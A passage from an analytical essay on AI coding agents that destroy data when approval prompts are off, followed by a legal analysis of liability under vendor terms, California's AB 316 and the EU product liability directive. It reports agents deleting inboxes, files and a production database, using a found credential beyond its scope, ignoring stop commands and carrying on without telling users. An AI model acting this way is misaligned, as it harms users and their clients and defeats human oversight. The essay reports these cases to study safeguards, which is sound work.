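Yue's real inbox was much larger. The conversation grew so long that OpenClaw condensed it and lost the instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting old emails in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes sent three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, but the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the computer and end OpenClaw's processes there, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

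Yue had asked the agent to wait for confirmation before every action, but OpenClaw didn't enforce that instruction and had permission to delete emails. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent could still have made suggestions but couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction.

Other agents have done damage too quickly for anyone to interrupt. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Whatever mode it was in, a user who looked away for two minutes would have missed the entire deletion.

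### PocketOS and Cursor

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes losing the company's live database on April 24, 2026. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

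The agent searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. A single request to Railway removed the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

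Crane never says which mode Cursor was in. A Cursor forum thread, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three modes from about that time: one that ran commands in a sandbox, one that asked every time and one that ran everything. The deletion could have happened in any of them, though in the first two someone would have had to approve the command or let it leave the sandbox. Qu and colleagues describe the deletion as happening without human confirmation, but Crane's complaint about a missing confirmation step is about Railway.

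An approval prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete` but identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. According to the agent's later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A user who made the same guess would have approved the deletion. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which may not describe what led to the deletion.

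Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The token gave access to everything in the account, and requests sent directly to Railway's servers deleted data immediately, while people who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added that delay to direct requests. Crane complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer them but didn't make the option obvious.

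A user's memory may not be enough to establish which mode was active. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user who always chose Allowlist says Cursor kept switching to Auto-review, and that a command it ran without approval caused the loss of a database. This is one person's report, and the cause is unknown, but it shows why investigators need the product's logs.

### 290 reports of file damage

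*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports about 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm.

Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and mistakes by the model contributed to 168. User review played a part in 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts, so at least six involved both.

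In some cases, the user had allowed the deletions. In one report, an agent repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete configuration files, and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. In another, a Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Yue's experience wasn't unusual either. In 28 reports, the agent lost an instruction when the product condensed a long conversation, and in 38 it ignored an instruction it still had.

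Among reports of harm or attacks where the outcome was known, users couldn't fully reverse the damage in 40%, needed substantial effort to repair it in 29%, and could easily fix it in 31%. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, without warning the user.

Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't mean bypass mode adds little risk, because the reports cover many products over two years and some describe no harm. People are also more likely to post about a deleted home folder than about a small mistake they fixed in a minute.

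### A file system that can undo an agent's changes

The researchers behind the 290-report study built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command on what looks like the computer's normal files, but YoloFS stores any changes separately.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the changed files for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
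3. If a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. The user can answer once or save a rule for that file or folder.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

YoloFS maps each path to an original file, a changed copy, or nothing if the agent deleted the file. It logs every change to this map and returns to a snapshot by using the log to rebuild the map as it was then. Git can also restore earlier versions, but only of files it tracks, and an agent can delete git's own records.

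The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the task, though the user could still discard them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the remaining one.

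On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Codex also needed 0.4.

These tests had no real users. In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, a person would have had to spot it in the final review, and someone who approves prompts without reading them might also commit changes without reading them. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of changed files.

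YoloFS's undo could have helped with only one of the four incidents above, the Antigravity deletion, and only if it had happened on Linux. The other three changed data on remote services, which a file system on the user's computer can't restore. At PocketOS, YoloFS might have prompted the user before the agent opened the file containing the token, but only if that file was in a protected location.

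### Overeager actions with prompts turned off

Qu and colleagues tested how often agents go beyond what users ask for in harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish, some project files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted that file.

The full benchmark has 500 scenarios. Fixed rules check the files and the agent's actions, and count a run as overeager if the agent did at least one forbidden thing. The table shows the results for the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four products, including Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands:

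| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to permission design. They say OpenHands asks before continuing, and they contrast it with three products that are more permissive.

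Their setup doesn't support that explanation well. They turned off confirmation in OpenHands, ran Claude Code in bypass mode, and ran Codex with neither prompts nor a sandbox. OpenHands' low rate therefore can't come from a person refusing actions at approval prompts. OpenHands' tools or its instructions to the model may make agents more cautious. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so doing less work doesn't explain its low rate.

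The benchmark shows that the software around a model can greatly affect how the model behaves when nobody is approving its actions. To measure the effect of approval prompts, researchers would have to run the same product with and without them and have people answer the prompts.

The exact rates are also uncertain. When two people checked a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the rules had marked as overeager. The 27.7% also can't be a share of exactly 500 runs, the total stated in the paper, because 138 runs would be 27.6% and 139 would be 27.8%.

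Clear instructions reduced overeager actions. In this study, Qu and colleagues took 76 scenarios and removed the statement of what the user had authorised. The rate of overeager actions rose from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, which is the rise Yan cites, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. In the larger and more varied benchmark, stating the limits more clearly in the prompt made a difference of only about three percentage points.

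### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

The closest thing to a comparison of real harm between modes comes from the flagged Claude Code sessions that Anthropic examined, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Unrequested harm with a severity score of at least 7 occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. A score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic says the gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

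These percentages don't show how often harm happens in ordinary sessions, because they leave out all the sessions that the safety system didn't flag. They can even suggest a difference between modes where none exists. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 10 of which contain serious harm, and the system flags all 10:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
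| Sessions with serious harm | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged sessions without serious harm | 150 | 400 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 10 of 160, or 6.3% | 10 of 410, or 2.4% |

In this invented example, the two modes are equally safe, yet the shares match Anthropic's. The modes differ only in that the system flagged more sessions without serious harm in auto mode, which could happen if people used that mode for longer tasks. If the system flagged more sessions without serious harm in manual mode instead, auto mode would look worse than it was.

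Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could also explain part of the gap. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally do their riskiest work in manual mode, and mistakes in that work are more likely to score 7 or above.

Manual approval also doesn't guarantee that a person saw each action. Many Claude Code users have saved rules that let nearly any command run, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have happened without an approval prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged sessions it compared or how often the model's ratings were wrong, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

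The comparison is still evidence that serious, unrequested harm happens in sessions with manual approval.

### The missing figures for bypass mode

Anthropic reported no harm rate for bypass mode, so nobody can tell from its data how much risk users take on when they switch from manual or auto mode to bypass mode. No other vendor appears to have published a per-session harm rate for bypass mode either.

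Some actions that Anthropic's reviewing model blocked show what could happen without it. In one long session at the company, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. In bypass mode, no reviewing model would have checked those commands. This evidence comes from three selected examples, which don't show how often agents attempt such actions.

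If one session in 10,000 caused serious harm, researchers would have to examine about 30,000 randomly sampled sessions to have a 95% chance of finding one case, and many more to compare rates of harm between modes.

Anthropic could start by using data it probably already has to divide the number of harmful sessions its safety system flagged in each mode by all the sessions in that mode from the same accounts. This would give a rate per session instead of a share of flagged sessions, though it would miss any harm the system didn't flag. The rates would be more informative if Anthropic compared similar tasks and separated sessions inside containers from those on users' own machines. A user who runs bypass mode only in a disposable container may cause no lasting harm, which would lower the mode's average rate without making the mode safer on an ordinary computer.

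## Who is responsible after a user turns approvals off

A user who turns approvals off usually bears the loss if the agent damages their own files, because vendors' terms put that risk on the user. But a client whose data the agent deletes never agreed to those terms, and can seek compensation from the user, the user's employer and perhaps the vendor.

Moral responsibility, contractual risk and legal liability can fall on different people. A vendor might deserve some of the blame for a confusing approval prompt yet owe the user almost nothing under their contract. An employer might have to compensate a client for a mistake that no manager knew about.

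### What users accept in vendors' terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) uses "Actions" to mean things Claude does on the user's behalf, such as operating software. Under the US version, users are responsible for all Actions. They also accept that Actions may not work as they intended, and agree not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. In bypass mode, however, a user can check a deletion only after it has happened.

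These terms do not distinguish between permission modes. A user is equally responsible for a deletion whether they approved it or never saw it. Turning approvals off therefore changes little under this contract, because the user already carried the risk in manual mode.

Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* compares the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. All four leave most of the risk with the user, and none accepts a duty of loyalty to the user. The table shows the three for which the damage cap is clear:

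| Vendor | Terms dated | Who carries the risk | Most the vendor will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | The user, for all inputs and Actions; service "as is" | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google | May 2024 | The user, for activity on the account; service "as is" | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| xAI | April 2026 | The user, at their "sole risk"; service "as is" | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater |

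Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from Google. Even that isn't guaranteed, since Anthropic first excludes liability for all damages as far as the law allows and then caps whatever remains.

Users agree to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its losses and legal costs if someone makes a claim over their use of Claude's Actions. This obligation has no cap, whereas Anthropic's liability to a $20 subscriber is limited to about $120.

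The law can override these clauses, and Anthropic acknowledges that some places don't allow them. Anthropic has a separate version of the terms for people whose contract is with its Irish company, so the US cap may not apply to them. Businesses that use an Anthropic API key agree to commercial terms instead.

### What a warning dialog proves

A saved acceptance of Claude Code's bypass warning is good evidence that someone knew the checks would be off, which makes it harder for a user to claim that nobody warned them.

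A user's acceptance of the warning is weak evidence of what they understood. The warning appears before the agent has proposed any action, so it can't describe the action that later goes wrong. According to Composio's *Claude Code’s --dangerously-skip-permissions*, Claude Code stores the acceptance in the user's settings. If the user copies those settings to a new computer, the acceptance may go with them, so the record doesn't necessarily show who accepted the warning or for which computer.

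A user also can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A freelancer who clicks through the warning hasn't waived a client's right to compensation. If the client sues, the warning may count against the freelancer, because it shows that they knew of the danger and went ahead.

### Did the user choose the risk?

The case for blaming the user is fairly strong when the user loses only their own work. They could have stayed in manual mode, and the launch flag contains the word "dangerously". They also knew better than Anthropic which files they needed to keep. Since turning prompts off saved them time, it seems fair that they also bear the losses.

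One reply is that a vendor shares some responsibility when users turn approvals off if it knows that the prompts wear them out. Anthropic itself writes that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. But tiredness better explains why someone would leave manual mode than why they would choose bypass mode on a computer full of irreplaceable files.

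Another reply is that the missing prompt might not have prevented the loss. If it would have shown only `npm test`, a careful user would probably have approved it too. In that case, turning prompts off was careless in general but didn't cause this particular loss. This matters in court because a claimant has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm.

Vendors also decide what the alternatives are. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and breaks some common tools, so a user who wanted fewer prompts in early 2026 had to do some work to get them safely. This argument has become weaker since then, because a developer who picks bypass mode now has usually passed over a reviewing model they could have selected with the same keyboard shortcut.

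A third party, such as a client who lost their records, didn't choose a mode, read a warning or save any time. They have a good moral claim against the user, the vendor or both, whatever those two owe each other.

### When nobody chose the mode

If a user is in auto mode only because Anthropic made it the default, it is hard to say they chose the risk. Anthropic can reply that, in its tests, auto mode protects people better than they protect themselves. That is a reasonable defence of the default, but it doesn't show that a particular user agreed to the remaining risk.

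Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes personally, but someone could easily be working on a live database in auto mode without ever having read that advice. Under the consumer terms, they are just as responsible for the result as someone who read the advice and ignored it.

The default also changes who made the last decision before the harm. In manual mode, the vendor can point out that a person approved the command, but in auto mode the vendor's own model approved it. The user may still be at fault for making a vague request or giving the agent too much access.

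VS Code's worktree sessions always use Allow all, so they are a clearer example of a mode the user didn't choose. Microsoft says the Allow all warning appears the first time a user selects that level, so a developer who only wanted a separate copy of the project might never see it.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

Under California's general negligence rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the harm on themselves. A developer would have trouble showing ordinary care after ignoring Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in a container, or after leaving a credential for a live database where the agent could find it.

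Since January 1, 2026, California defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. It covers the developer who ran the agent as well as the company that built it.

The law bars one defense but doesn't decide who is liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and who else was at fault. Anthropic could argue that the user chose bypass mode, and the user could argue that the agent did something no reasonable person would have expected. The user's argument is close to the barred defense, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

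The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the law, found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence. It also notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Business groups feared that the draft would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text expressly preserves evidence on the three subjects they named.

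The committee gives one example of a defendant trying the defence, a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

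Moffatt's case is useful mainly as an example of a tribunal firmly rejecting that argument. It was decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind American courts. The case also concerned false information on a company's own website, while disputes over bypass mode involve a user who ran another company's product and changed its settings.

A pending case concerns vendor liability more directly. On September 29, 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that the company knew were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no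 merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Even a ruling against OpenAI might not help someone harmed by a customer's agent. The suit treats the agents as OpenAI's own, so it doesn't involve a user who turned approvals off and could share the blame.

US product liability law is an uncertain alternative to a negligence claim. It can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. They also often reject non-contract claims for purely financial losses. A business that lost only bookings may therefore do better suing the firm it had a contract with.

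### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law will soon treat software, including AI systems, as a product under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

As of December 5, 2026, the directive doesn't apply yet. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, and member states have until December 9 to put it into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published in late summer by the law firm Reed Smith, reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another 12 countries had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress. People generally can't sue a private company under a directive itself, so they could have to wait if their country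 misses the deadline.

Coding agents already on sale may fall under the old rules at first. A software update can bring a product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", which roughly means a change to how the product works that raises the risk and that the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. Lawyers could argue over whether a new default permission mode meets that test.

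Several of the new rules bear directly on permission settings:

- **Warnings:** A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe simply by adding warnings, so the bypass dialog wouldn't settle the matter.
- **Inattention:** Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, include a machine user's predictable lapse of concentration. Approval fatigue looks very similar.
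- **Products meant to prevent harm:** Courts must consider whether a product such as a smoke alarm failed to do its job. A claimant could say the same of a reviewing model that let a dangerous command through, though no product catches everything and one miss wouldn't prove a defect.
- **Better versions:** A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The arrival of auto mode therefore doesn't by itself make bypass mode defective.
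- **Contract terms:** A vendor can't use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim.
- **Evidence:** A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs showing the permission mode. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely.

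Under the directive, a court can reduce or remove the vendor's liability if a user's own carelessness contributed to their loss. But if the agent harms someone else, the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the vendor owes that person. Either claimant must still prove that the agent was defective, and a vendor would argue that a mode labelled as having no checks did what people should expect.

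The largest gap in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive is in the kinds of loss it covers. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes, even if they also used it privately. Most of the damage that coding agents do is to professional data. Someone whose family photo archive was deleted could claim for the loss, including the cost of recovering the photos, but a company could not claim for a deleted database. Owners also get no compensation if they can restore the files from a backup for free.

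The directive also excludes lost money unless the loss follows from damage it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies that count as manufacturers because they sell AI agents under their own brand. Such a company could be liable if its agent injured someone, but not if the agent only wasted money.

The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act is enough. For now, a European business that loses data has to rely on its contracts and national law.

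### Contracts an agent makes

An agent that makes purchases may also commit the user to pay for something they didn't want. In the United States, under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect just because software acting for one side formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to that side. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

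A user who let an assistant shop without asking would struggle to cancel an order just because they never saw it. They could argue that the purchase went so far beyond their instructions that it wasn't theirs. The uniform act's rule for correcting mistakes protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system, so it fits poorly when the buyer's own assistant orders the wrong size.

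Banks may not cover the loss either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by their AI agents. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet require users to approve each purchase separately, which gives them a chance to prevent a mistake but also makes it harder to claim later that they didn't authorize the order.

### Employers whose staff use bypass mode

An employer is generally liable to outsiders for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employee broke a company rule. A written ban on bypass mode may justify disciplining a developer who uses it, but it doesn't normally defeat a client's claim against the company.

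A client could also claim that the employer itself was negligent. Claude Code and VS Code both let organisations block their least supervised modes, and bypass mode is common enough that an employer should expect some developers to use it. An employer that relied on a written policy would have to explain why it hadn't blocked the mode. An employer that blocked it and required a sandbox would have a better defence, although it could still be liable for an employee's mistake.

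Employers also have some moral responsibility for the conditions in which staff choose a mode. If developers can meet a manager's deadlines only by leaving several agents running, it is unfair to treat bypass mode as the developers' decision alone.

Developers who use a personal subscription for work take on an extra risk because they, not their employer, have accepted Anthropic's consumer terms, including the promise to cover Anthropic's losses. If they signed up with a work email address, Anthropic may link the account to the employer's, which would let the employer monitor and control it. The employer could then protect the developer by blocking bypass mode. If it doesn't, the link could be used as evidence that it had the power to block the mode.

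### A worked example: a client's deleted data

Suppose a developer at a small web agency in California is fixing a login problem for a physiotherapy clinic. She runs Claude Code in bypass mode on her work laptop, using a personal subscription that costs $100 a month. The agency's handbook forbids bypass mode, but nobody has blocked it. The agent finds a database password in the project and deletes the clinic's live bookings. The clinic has no backup and loses $60,000, mostly in missed appointments.

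The deletion prompt that Anthropic keeps in bypass mode wouldn't have helped, because this agent sent its delete request to a database.

| Claim | Likely basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic against agency | Breach of contract, or negligence by the agency or its employee | Any cap in their contract |
| Clinic against developer | Negligence | Limits on claims for financial loss, and her ability to pay |
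| Clinic against Anthropic | Negligence or a defective product | Proving carelessness or a defect |
| Developer against Anthropic | Breach of contract | "As is" terms and a $600 cap |
| Anthropic against developer | Her promise to cover its losses | Whether a court would enforce it |

The clinic would probably pursue the agency first, because the two have a contract and the agency may have insurance. Under AB 316, the agency couldn't defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy, but it could point out that the clinic kept no backup, which might matter in a negligence claim. If the court put 20% of the fault on the clinic, the award would fall from $60,000 to $48,000.

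The agency might try to recover that money from the developer, but she would reply that the agency gave her access to the live database and left bypass mode available. Her employment contract and local labour law would affect the outcome. Morally, she took an unnecessary risk with someone else's data, and the agency made that easy.

The clinic could also sue Anthropic, and the damage cap wouldn't bind it because it never accepted the terms. Anthropic would point to the flag, the warning and its advice to use a container. The clinic might answer that Anthropic knew many people used the mode, and that a product for programmers shouldn't delete a live database while fixing a login page. If the clinic won, Anthropic could ask the developer to cover the payment under her subscription terms. She could owe far more than $600, the most she could recover from Anthropic.

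The case against Anthropic would be somewhat stronger if she had been in auto mode by default, because Anthropic's reviewing model would have approved the deletion and she would never have accepted a bypass warning. The clinic would still have to prove that the model or the product's design fell short of reasonable care, and the agency would still have to explain why a developer fixing a login page could delete the bookings.

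The directive wouldn't help a similar clinic in Europe, because its bookings are professional data. Suppose instead that, after the new rules take effect, the developer is sorting a family's private photos and the agent deletes the only copies. The family could claim from Anthropic without proving negligence if the agent was defective. Neither the developer's decision to use bypass mode nor the cap in her subscription terms would reduce what Anthropic owed the family.
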